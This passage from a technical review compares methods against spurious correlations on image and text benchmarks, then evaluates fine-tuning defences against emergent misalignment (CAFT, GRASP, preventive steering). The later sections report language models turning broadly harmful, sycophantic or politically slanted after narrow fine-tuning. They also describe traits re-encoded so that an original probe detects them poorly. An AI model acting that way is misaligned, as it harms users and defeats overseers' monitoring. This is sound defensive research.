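On Waterbirds, SCER is 12.6 points ahead of GroupDRO but only 0.2 ahead of last-layer retraining, which needs no group labels for the main training data. Park and colleagues leave last-layer retraining out of their main table because they include only methods that use group labels throughout. Last-layer retraining also has an advantage on this benchmark because it can fit the last layer on validation images, which include 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set.

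The GroupDRO score of 78.6% is also unusually low. In the same comparison, simple reweighting reached 86.9%. Other papers report GroupDRO scores of 82.2% (*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026)), 86.5% (*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026)), 89.9% (*SAGE* (2026)) and 91.4% (*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026)). The 91.4% matches Sagawa and colleagues' original result and is slightly above SCER's 91.2%.

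These scores are not all independent. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation* takes many of its baseline scores from the papers that introduced those methods, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* reruns baselines only on datasets without published scores. A single unusually good or bad run can therefore appear in several tables.

GroupDRO's scores vary partly because of the algorithm itself. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes it as highly sensitive to the random starting point and to noisy minority examples early in training. To reduce this sensitivity, the paper gives all groups equal weight at first and lets the weights adapt only once the head has stabilised.

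The point at which training stops also matters. Park and colleagues ran a second comparison against GroupDRO with early stopping, using an earlier paper's experimental set-up and scores.

| Benchmark | SCER | GroupDRO with early stopping | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.7% | 90.7% | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 91.9% | 90.6% | 1.3 |
| MultiNLI | 77.9% | 73.5% | 4.4 |
| CivilComments, four groups | 82.9% | 80.4% | 2.5 |

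On Waterbirds, GroupDRO gained 12 points from the change of protocol, while SCER gained half a point. SCER may be less sensitive to the training set-up, or the first GroupDRO run may have gone badly. Running SCER's code with both weights set to zero would help settle this, but Park and colleagues report such a run only for ColorMNIST and CelebA. The 4.4-point gain on MultiNLI also depends on the baseline. GroupDRO scored 76.0% on MultiNLI in Park and colleagues' first comparison and 77.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, close to SCER's 77.9%.

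Even the ranking of the baselines can change from one dataset to another. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, last-layer retraining beat GroupDRO by 12.4 points on Waterbirds but fell behind it by 7.5 points on MultiNLI. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used a different collection of datasets and found that GroupDRO generally corrected classifiers more strongly than last-layer retraining but took longer to converge.

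### Very rare and missing groups

SCER's clearest gains are on ColorMNIST when a group is very small or absent. At 99% correlation, the smallest group has 138 of the 30,000 training images, and SCER reached 56.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 38.7% for GroupDRO and 47.5% for PDE. The gain over GroupDRO is much larger than the variation between seeds. The gain over PDE is less certain, because PDE's scores had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across only three runs.

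SCER's result is still poor in absolute terms. Random guessing gets about 50% in every group, so SCER was only six points above chance, while the ceiling was about 75%. GroupDRO and PDE did worse than chance on their worst groups, which suggests that they still relied on colour.

In the other test, Park and colleagues removed one group completely. The training set contained:

- 15,249 images of class 0 in the first colour
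- no images of class 0 in the second colour
- 3,000 images of class 1 in the first colour
- 11,751 images of class 1 in the second colour

GroupDRO cannot give more weight to a group with no examples. But class 1 appears in both colours, so the difference between its two group means still estimates the spurious direction. The difference between the two class means in the first colour gives the core direction. If the four group means form a parallelogram, these differences also determine the mean of the missing group.

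A variation on the Gaussian example shows how this can help. Class 0 in the first colour has its mean at (0, 0), with Dc = (2, 0), Ds = (1, 3) and unit scatter in every direction. The means of class 1 are (2, 0) in the first colour and (3, 3) in the second, and the missing group, class 0 in the second colour, has its mean at (1, 3). With unlimited data, GroupDRO on the three available groups learns the head (1, 0), with its boundary where the first coordinate equals 1. Its highest error on those groups is 15.9%, but its error on the missing group is 50% because that group's mean lies on the boundary. The head (3, −1) is orthogonal to Ds. With its boundary halfway between the classes, its error is 17.1% in all four groups, including the missing one.

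GroupDRO does not favour the second head, because the second colour moves class 1 further onto the correct side and the harm to class 0 does not appear in the training data. A penalty on β·Ds adds the missing constraint. It relies on colour having the same effect on both classes, which nobody can check without images from the missing group. ColorMNIST suits this assumption because the experimenters colour both classes in the same way.

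SCER scored 59.6% in this test, higher than its 56.0% at 99% correlation, even though this test sounds harder. This is probably because the 3,000 images of class 1 in the first colour give a much better estimate of the spurious direction than a few hundred rare examples. The validation data may also have helped. Park and colleagues describe ColorMNIST's validation set as balanced, so the group missing from training could still influence the choice of checkpoint.

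SCER's missing-group result does not cover the case where both rare groups are missing. The method would then have no spurious direction to estimate, because each class would appear with only one value of the attribute. In *Automated Background Swapping*, removing both rare groups from Waterbirds lowered GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy from 82.2% to 27.6%.

### Do both alignment terms help?

Park and colleagues varied one weight at a time while keeping the other at a fixed nonzero value. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

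| Benchmark | Weight varied | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST, 95% correlation | Core | 71.6% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| ColorMNIST, 95% correlation | Spurious | 71.6% | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| CelebA | Core | 91.1% | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| CelebA | Spurious | 91.0% | 90.9% | 90.7% |

On ColorMNIST, the score was 70.7% with neither term, 71.6% with either term alone and 72.8% with the best combination. This 2.1-point gain is much larger than the variation between seeds and closes about half the gap to the 75% ceiling. The result supports using both terms, though the spurious term improved on the core term alone only at its highest weight.

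The CelebA results give less support for the spurious term. Raising the spurious weight from 0 to 1 at a fixed core weight lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 90.7%. With three seeds, a 0.3-point drop is too small to show that the spurious term does harm, but adding it clearly did not improve on the core term alone in this series. Every run with at least one term scored between 90.7% and 91.4%, so the choice of term made little difference.

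The run with neither term scored 89.0% on CelebA, so adding either term appears to gain about two points. However, that run's average and worst-group figures, and their standard deviations, are identical to the GroupDRO figures that Park and colleagues quote from Yang and colleagues. If Park and colleagues reused those figures instead of training the model again, differences in code or tuning could explain some of the gain.

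Another ablation changes how the penalty measures alignment. SCER scales the weight vectors and directions using the covariance of the embeddings, which makes the penalty similar to the alignment in the error formula. Scaling by ordinary length instead lowered worst-group accuracy on ColorMNIST from 72.8% to 70.0%, slightly below GroupDRO's 70.7%. The result favours the scaling that the theory suggests, but the change also alters the size of the penalty relative to the classification loss, so a fair comparison would tune the penalty weights separately for each version.

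Park and colleagues also plot worst-group accuracy against the two alignment terms. Accuracy tends to decrease with the spurious term and increase with the core term, as the formula predicts. But a better-trained network may improve on all three measures, so the plots cannot show that changing alignment caused the change in accuracy. A more direct test would be to put the measured alignments into the formula and compare the predicted error with the actual error in each group.

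In plots of Waterbirds embeddings made with t-SNE, which tries to keep near neighbours close together, ERM's embeddings cluster by background and SCER's by type of bird. This suggests that SCER changed the encoder as well as the head. But t-SNE distorts distances and directions, so the plots cannot show how much background information remains or whether the head uses it. Embeddings can form separate clusters for land and water even if the head doesn't use that difference to classify birds.

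### ElRep's scores

ElRep penalises the size of the embeddings, without needing to identify a spurious direction. Wen and colleagues added it to five training methods. Below are the worst-group accuracies for three of them, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.0% (97.1%) | 45.0% (94.8%) | 58.2% (92.2%) |
| ERM with ElRep | 79.8% (89.5%) | 52.6% (95.5%) | 60.5% (91.5%) |
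| GroupDRO | 86.7% (93.2%) | 86.3% (90.5%) | 69.4% (89.6%) |
| GroupDRO with ElRep | 88.8% (92.9%) | 91.4% (92.8%) | 70.5% (79.0%) |
| PDE | 90.3% (92.4%) | 91.0% (92.0%) | 71.5% (86.3%) |
| PDE with ElRep | 90.4% (91.6%) | 91.4% (92.4%) | 71.7% (80.7%) |

ElRep raised worst-group accuracy in every case, but by at most 0.4 points when added to PDE, the strongest baseline. On CivilComments, adding ElRep lowered average accuracy by 10.6 points for GroupDRO and 5.6 for PDE. These are large drops for a method whose theory predicts little harm to ordinary performance.

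With ERM on Waterbirds, the choice of penalty made little difference to worst-group accuracy, which was 78.8% with the nuclear norm alone, 78.0% with the Frobenius norm alone and 78.9% with ordinary weight decay on the head. Average accuracy in all these runs was about 89% to 90%, far below the 97.1% for plain ERM. Wen and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier studies, so differences between training runs may explain part of the change from plain ERM seen with all three penalties. CelebA provides better evidence for combining the two norms, because ERM stayed at about 44% with either norm alone but reached 52.6% with ElRep, which uses both.

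Park and colleagues compare SCER with the GroupDRO version of ElRep, which scored 88.8% on Waterbirds, rather than the PDE version, which scored 90.4%. In their own runs, ElRep did much worse than GroupDRO, scoring 72.1% against 85.6% on MetaShift and 46.5% against 73.1% on ColorMNIST at 80% correlation. Tuning may explain the gap. Wen and colleagues tried nuclear-norm weights from 0.0001 to 0.001 and Frobenius weights ten times smaller, whereas Park and colleagues drew both weights uniformly between 0 and 1. If the two implementations scale the penalties in the same way, almost every setting in Park and colleagues' search was far too strong.

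### Changing the scores after training

Some of the gains in this literature may come from moving the decision boundary, which can be done without changing alignment. Seo and Han (2025), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, multiply each class's score by a constant after training and predict the class with the highest scaled score. They choose the constants that maximise a measure such as worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The search takes a few seconds and leaves the network unchanged.

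A second version divides the validation embeddings into 20 clusters and chooses separate constants for each. For each test image, it uses the constants of the nearest cluster. The table gives worst-group accuracy for both versions.

| Benchmark | Method | No scaling | One set of constants | Separate constants by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ERM | 34.5% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 88.4% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
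| Waterbirds | ERM | 76.3% | 81.6% | 89.3% |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 88.0% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| CivilComments | ERM | 54.5% | 65.5% | 67.0% |
| CivilComments | GroupDRO | 67.7% | 68.8% | 69.6% |

ERM's 48-point gain on CelebA came without any new training. If the scores are probabilities, multiplying them by constants is equivalent to moving a two-class boundary. In the Gaussian model, this can remove the error from an off-centre boundary but cannot change the alignments. Only about 15% of CelebA images show blond hair, which can bias ERM towards "not blond", so much of its failure on blond men seems to come from the boundary's position.

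On Waterbirds, using one set of constants improved ERM by only 5.3 points, while using separate constants for each cluster improved it by 13. If the clusters partly separate land from water, separate constants can move the boundary in opposite directions on the two backgrounds and cancel some of the spurious shift. This is similar to how TIE translates image embeddings.

Seo and Han choose different scaling constants for each measure, so ERM's 82.8% worst-group accuracy and its best average accuracy of 95.8% did not come from the same classifier. Scaling also needs enough labelled validation data. With 1% of the CelebA validation set, one set of constants still gave 79.2% worst-group accuracy, but the standard deviation rose to 10.3 points. Using separate constants for each cluster gave only 60.4%.

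Seo and Han compare whole trade-offs between average and worst-group accuracy using a measure they call robust coverage. For each level of average accuracy from 0 to 1, they find the highest worst-group accuracy that scaling can achieve while keeping average accuracy at or above that level, then average the results. On CelebA, ERM had a coverage of 83.0% and GroupDRO 87.3%, so GroupDRO improved the trade-off itself. JTT, which trains a second time with more weight on examples the first network misclassified, had a worse trade-off than ERM, with a coverage of 77.3%, although its worst-group accuracy before scaling was 75.1%, more than twice ERM's.

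Measuring how much of SCER's gain comes from better alignment would require the same test. On Waterbirds, scaling added 1.1 points to GroupDRO with one set of constants and 2.8 points with separate constants for each cluster. SCER beat early-stopped GroupDRO by 1.0 point. The networks and training runs differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods, but scaling, which takes a few seconds, can produce gains as large as SCER's.

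### Independent tests and newer models

The best independent evidence for SCER comes from *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026), in which Ahammed, Cui and colleagues compared it with other methods on Waterbirds. All methods used the same data splits, optimisation settings and encoder: DINOv3, a newer image encoder that learns from unlabelled pictures. SCER reached 92.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 88.2% for GroupDRO and 89.1% for Hierarchical-DRO, which also allows for shifts within groups. Ahammed and colleagues' own method, designed for a different problem, scored 83.0%, so they had no obvious interest in favouring SCER.

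Their results for each group make it possible to estimate what changed.

| Group | GroupDRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 89.4% | 94.4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 88.3% | 92.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 95.5% | 92.9% |

SCER did better than GroupDRO on both rare groups and worse on both common ones, as the theory predicts when a head relies less on the background. In the Gaussian model, we can convert each group's accuracy into a distance from the boundary in standard deviations. The difference between the two backgrounds within a class gives the spurious alignment, and the average over all four groups gives half the core alignment. By this calculation, spurious alignment, averaged over the two classes, fell from about 0.9 with GroupDRO to 0.2 with SCER. Core alignment barely changed, from 3.32 to 3.25. The gain therefore seems to come from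 suppressing the background, not from a stronger core signal.

The methods in this Waterbirds comparison shared optimisation settings, so some may not have performed at their best. The comparison also did not include last-layer retraining, the closest rival in Park and colleagues' results.

*UNMASK* (2026) provides a second independent test, on MultiNLI with negation as the spurious attribute. With BERT, SCER scored 73.9% on the worst group, compared with 62.1% for ERM and 73.2% for a product-of-experts method, which trains a classifier alongside a deliberately biased one. The worst group has only 87 test examples, so SCER's lead over the product-of-experts method amounts to two more correct answers out of 261 over three runs. With RoBERTa, SCER tied with two product-of-experts methods at 77.0%, while ERM scored 71.3%. The comparison did not include GroupDRO, so it does not separate the effect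 of SCER's alignment terms from that of its group weighting.

The same test compared SCER's penalty with LEACE, a projection method. LEACE scored 35.2% with BERT, 27 points below ERM, and matched ERM with RoBERTa. LEACE may have deleted part of the class signal in BERT because negation correlates with class, but that does not explain why the score did not also drop with RoBERTa.

Other methods have higher published scores than SCER on some benchmarks. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing* lists 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA for CPT, a 2024 method that also uses group labels. *SAGE* lists 92.9% on Waterbirds for last-layer retraining. Park and colleagues did not compare SCER with CPT.

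*BiasFlow* (2026) regularises the encoder with a related penalty based on the centres of groups of embeddings. Like SCER, it needs labels for the spurious attribute. Adding it to several existing methods improved or preserved worst-group accuracy in every test, and average accuracy stayed within two points. The gains were largest on a version of CelebA where the task was to detect a smile and both gender and age were spurious attributes.

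## Do these methods work when fine-tuning language models?

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller dataset to teach it a task. In this dataset, the task may be correlated with an unwanted trait, such as malice or a political slant. Several methods suppress a direction during fine-tuning to try to keep the model from learning the trait.

In these experiments, researchers measure how often the trait appears in answers to unrelated prompts, and they score the task separately. They do not measure worst-group error because there are no classes to compare, and often every training example has both the task and the trait. Such a dataset is like a version of Waterbirds with only waterbirds on water, where neither differences between group means nor GroupDRO could separate the bird from the background.

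The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions (Betley et al., 2025).

### Projecting a concept out during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT; Casademunt et al., 2025) uses orthogonal projection to remove chosen directions from the model's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers. The projection applies throughout training, so the model cannot use these directions to lower its loss. CAFT turns the projection off for testing, whereas LEACE keeps its projection in place.

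CAFT finds candidate directions with principal component analysis (CAFT-PCA) or with a sparse autoencoder (CAFT-SAE), a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Someone must then judge which candidates represent the unwanted concept. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), CAFT-PCA cut the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter model.

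The same kind of projection can also remove the task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) computed a "persona" subspace from a 14B model before any fine-tuning, using the differences in its activations on identical responses when the prompt described the speaker as reckless or as careful. Projecting this subspace out during fine-tuning on bad advice lowered misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. But adherence to the narrow task also fell, from 0.902 to zero. The task was itself to give reckless advice, so it overlapped with the trait being removed. Both scores also came from the same alignment ratings, which makes them hard to separate.

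CAFT sometimes removes less. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied it to other narrow fine-tunes, projecting out five directions in which fine-tuning had changed the activations. This modestly reduced the biases that these directions revealed, but substantial bias remained in every model.

### GRASP

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that deleting a direction from the activations goes too far, because the pretrained model may use it for the task. Their method, GRASP, changes the gradients instead. It works with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains a low-rank matrix ΔW to add to each weight matrix W. It has three stages:

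1. Fine-tune the model normally and save each ΔW.
2. For each ΔW, compute the top left and right singular vectors, u₁ and v₁. These are the output and input directions of the strongest part of the update.
3. Discard the trained ΔW and fine-tune again from the pretrained model. At each step, replace the gradient G of every adapted matrix with G − (u₁ᵀGv₁)u₁v₁ᵀ.

The third stage keeps u₁ᵀWv₁ at its pretrained value, to a first approximation. The model can still use what it learned about the trait in pretraining, but fine-tuning cannot strengthen the link between the input direction v₁ and the output direction u₁. The method requires two training runs but no labels for the trait.

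The theory splits each example's gradient into a trait part and a task part, and makes three assumptions:

1. The trait is coherent. Its part of the gradient is αᵢuvᵀ, where u and v are the same unit vectors for every example and only the positive number αᵢ varies. Its average is ᾱ.
2. The task is complex. Its average gradient M spreads about equally over r singular directions, so none has a strength above ‖M‖/√r, where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm. Individual examples add independent noise with a mean squared size of at most τ².
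3. The trait is surprising. The pretrained model did not expect it to accompany the task, so ᾱ is much larger than ‖M‖ and τ/√N, where N is the number of examples.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' first theorem treats ΔW as proportional to the sum of the example gradients and shows that

|u₁·u| |v₁·v| ≥ 1 − 2‖M‖/(ᾱ√r) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N))

A value of 1 would mean that the top singular vectors match the trait exactly. If we ignore the noise and write m for ‖M‖/√r, the bound follows from the fact that the top singular vectors maximise aᵀΔWb over unit vectors a and b. The trait's own vectors give a value of at least N(ᾱ − m), and the top singular vectors give at most N(ᾱ × overlap + m), where the overlap is the left-hand side of the theorem. Since the top singular vectors give the larger value, or an equal one, the overlap must be at least 1 − 2m/ᾱ.

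If the trait is five times as strong as the whole task gradient and the task has 25 directions, the overlap is at least 0.92. More data reduces the noise term but not the error from the task.

By the second theorem, the projection in stage three removes all of the trait's gradient except a fraction no larger than the error in the first theorem. It also removes at most about 1/√r of the task's average gradient, where r is the number of task directions. With 25 directions, that is 20%.

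Both theorems describe plain gradient descent, but the experiments use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient and so could move the weights along u₁v₁ᵀ after the projection. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked one of their models and found little such movement. The component along u₁v₁ᵀ averaged 0.718 of the size of ΔW after ordinary training and 0.015 with GRASP.

### Results with GRASP

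The main experiment fine-tuned a 32B coding model on insecure code. The task score is the share of held-out coding prompts for which the model wrote vulnerable code. The misalignment rates come from 100 answers to each of eight general questions, scored with two methods. CAFT's method excludes incoherent answers, while the one Gilligan-Lee and colleagues name after Betley includes them.

| Method | Misaligned, CAFT scoring | Misaligned, Betley scoring | Task score |
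|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT-PCA | 0.5% | Not reported | 84.8% |
| CAFT-SAE | 2.4% | Not reported | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, one epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, two epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP removed all the measured misalignment, with no misaligned answers among 800, and kept nearly all of the task score. The true misalignment rate could still be about 0.4%, so GRASP's advantage over CAFT-PCA is clearer on the task than on misalignment.

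The 59.1% probably includes many answers that were incoherent or consisted of code. Drake and Eberstadt followed Betley and colleagues' recipe for the same model and found that 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that rates also depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. It is therefore safest to compare methods only within one experiment.

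The second experiment used 7,049 conversations containing bad medical advice and a much smaller 1.5B model. GRASP lowered misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5% on CAFT's scoring. Adherence to the style of the training data, rated from 0 to 5 on medical prompts, stayed at 2.28. Projecting GRASP's directions out of the activations during training lowered misalignment only to 1.3%, but adherence rose to 2.85. Projecting them out only at test time gave 0.3% misalignment, but adherence fell to 1.18 and the model refused to answer 65 of 800 prompts. GRASP was therefore a good compromise, though not the best on either measure.

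The third experiment used training data from Reddit posts about personal finance, of which 70% leaned right and the rest were neutral. The model's score for right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 0.397 with GRASP. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also report better financial content with GRASP, which scored 0.99 against 0.77 for ordinary fine-tuning. However, the pretrained model scored 1.69, so fine-tuning had made the model worse at the task it was meant to teach, and GRASP undid only about a quarter of the loss. GRASP may have reduced the political drift partly because the model learned less from the posts overall.

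### How does a suppressed trait return?

The labelled direction in the table came from the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. GRASP's gradient projection used this direction in place of the singular vectors. On the Betley scoring, 1.0% of answers were misaligned after one epoch and 9.8% after two. On CAFT's scoring, the rate rose from 0.6% to 3.3%, close to the 4.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

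Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose that the model re-encoded the trait along new directions, but they did not measure those directions. Less training could also explain part of the low rate after one epoch, when the task score was only 78.8%. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), stopping early was enough to avoid misalignment from code. Ordinary fine-tuning for one epoch would have helped separate the two explanations.

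Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give direct evidence of re-encoding and derive how it happens. In their simplest model, an encoder W turns an input into an embedding, a fixed projection P deletes the direction that carries an unwanted feature xₛ, and a linear head w makes the prediction. Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. Gradient descent changes Wₛ, the column of W that encodes xₛ, at the rate

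−(Pw) E[δxₛ]

This always points along Pw, a direction that the projection keeps and the head already uses. With squared error, E[δxₛ] equals −βₛ just after the projection begins, where βₛ is the weight of xₛ in the best linear predictor. So if xₛ helps predict the target, a new encoding starts to grow immediately.

Suppose the first coordinate of the embedding carries the core feature, the second carries xₛ, and P deletes the second. The encoder can gradually add xₛ to the first coordinate until the prediction depends on xₛ as much as before. The second coordinate's weights receive no gradient, so they never change.

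A penalty leaves the same way out. Suppose the training data favour a total trait strength of 2, and the model can represent the trait along two directions with strengths z and z′. If we penalise only the first, the loss is

(2 − z − z′)² + λz²

For any positive λ, the minimum is at z = 0 and z′ = 2, where the penalty is zero and the trait has its full strength.

Fel and colleagues observed this movement in a trainable image network on a version of Waterbirds with no rare groups in the training data. A fixed penalty gave better worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, but the difference between the two backgrounds' mean embeddings turned away from the penalised direction. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

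Frequent updates can also leave the spurious feature in the network in a nonlinear form. In a small simulated network with nonlinear layers, Fel and colleagues recomputed a projection at different intervals. With 20 or more steps between updates, the feature returned in a linear form, often mixed with core features, and a fresh projection then cut accuracy to about 50%. With 10 or fewer steps, linear probes could not find the feature, but a nonlinear probe recovered it almost perfectly and the network still used it. As with other nonlinear information, this is mainly a danger when the projection is in the middle of a network.

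Fel and colleagues penalised language models for the harmfulness score that a probe computed from the models' own activations. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC for detecting harmful answers fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, while a newly fitted linear probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86. Training had re-encoded the information in a form that the original probe detected poorly. Harmful behaviour still fell, from about 0.70 to between 0.16 and 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. A penalty can therefore work even when the information is re-encoded, but a low penalty value is poor evidence that it has worked.

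Fel and colleagues also found a case where a penalty worked well. They trained OLMo 3 7B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which normally makes this model more sycophantic: it more often abandons its answer when a user objects. An automated judge found sycophancy in under 1% of the data, and filtering the data helped little. They then penalised

[(∇f(h)·v)(h·v)]²

where v is the sycophancy direction, h is the activation and f measures the model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. This is the RR-ClArC penalty with an extra factor for how strongly the activation contains the trait. It kept sycophancy close to its level before this training stage while preserving almost all of the gains on other benchmarks, and it also worked in models of 13B and 32B.

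Some re-encoding occurred here too, since the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931 while a refitted probe remained perfect. How strongly training pushes a model to rebuild a feature depends on how much the feature would reduce the remaining training loss. Sycophancy may have had little effect on that loss, which would explain why a fixed direction was good enough.

### Adding the trait instead of removing it

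Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for traits such as malice and sycophancy. A persona vector e is the difference between a model's average activations when a prompt asks for the trait and when a prompt asks for the opposite. Their main training-time remedy, preventive steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning:

h becomes h + αe

In the example where the data favour a trait strength of 2, adding the vector at strength 2 during training leaves nothing for the model to learn, so the strength is zero once the vector is removed for testing. Steering lowers the loss, whereas a penalty or projection leaves it high, so training still pushes the model to find another direction. Subtracting 2 would instead make the model learn a strength of 4 to compensate.

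Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared preventive steering with other defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. In a 7B model, steering reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 96.6% across four datasets. It preserved the narrow task on insecure code but not on medical data, where misaligned answers to medical questions fell from 51.7% to 29.7%. Steering also failed under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for generating correct answers. Ordinary training raised a 3B model's score on mathematics problems from 66.3% to 90.7%, but with steering the final score was 66.0% or 38.3%, depending on α.

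Steering can also affect other behaviour. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination. Even the strongest steering left between 28% and 95% of the trait, as scored by an automated judge. Steering against hallucination also cut the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points, while general knowledge scores barely changed. However, steering against sycophancy made one model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests on the same benchmark.

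Drake and Eberstadt observed the reverse effect that the example predicts. They fully fine-tuned a 7B model on bad medical advice while steering it away from its misaligned persona. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, while steering along random directions left the rate at or below its usual level. Their steering subtracted a direction, which can push the trait's coordinate below zero. CAFT instead uses projection, which sets the coordinate to zero, so this result does not show that CAFT would backfire.

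*Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) uses a penalty closer to those in this report. During safety tuning, it compares a model's activations with and without a prompt that assigns the model a trait, and penalises the part of the difference that lies in a trait subspace. It estimates this subspace once from the original model and keeps it fixed, so the penalty could also weaken if the model re-encodes the trait in other directions.

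### What if the trait is not the strongest part of the update?

GRASP always removes the strongest direction of the first update, whatever it represents. Suppose an update consists of one trait direction with strength 3 and three task directions with strength 1, all perpendicular. The top singular vectors match the trait direction, so GRASP removes the trait without affecting the task. If the trait's strength were 0.5, GRASP would remove one of the task directions and leave the trait untouched.

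The first theorem gives no useful guarantee once ᾱ falls to 2‖M‖/√r, twice the limit on a single task direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the theorem does not imply that the algorithm identifies a trait the pretrained model already associates with the task. They cite a control in which Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as teaching material and found no emergent misalignment. But the algorithm would still remove a direction from such an update, so someone has to inspect the direction before removing it.

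Comparing the first two singular values is a useful check on whether one direction dominates. The first was on average 2.3 times the second in the medical model and 2.8 times in the political one. However, this gap isn't enough to tell whether the dominant direction is the trait or the task, because a narrow task, such as always answering in one format, could produce the same pattern.

The trait may also occupy several directions. GRASP can remove the top k singular directions if each is stronger than the task and the noise, but weaker parts of the trait would remain. Drake and Eberstadt found that misalignment from bad medical advice was spread widely in a fully fine-tuned 32B model. When they kept only the strongest singular directions of the update, misalignment increased steadily with the number they kept. GRASP's results come from LoRA, which restricts the rank of the update, and may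 not hold for full fine-tuning.

Nadaf's experiments show how much the choice of direction matters when projecting gradients. Projecting the persona subspace out of the activations prevented misalignment, but projecting it out of the weight gradients left the misalignment rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection. That subspace accounted for only about 0.3% of the weight change in fine-tuned models, so blocking it hardly restricted training. GRASP avoids this particular problem by taking its directions from the weight update.

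Nadaf also tried a constraint closer to GRASP, blocking eight directions shared by the weight updates of several misaligned models. The share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model became much worse at portraying a bad character on request. The drop may have been small because a gradient constraint limits how a weight matrix changes but not which activations it receives. If earlier layers change those activations, the pretrained weights can still produce the trait.
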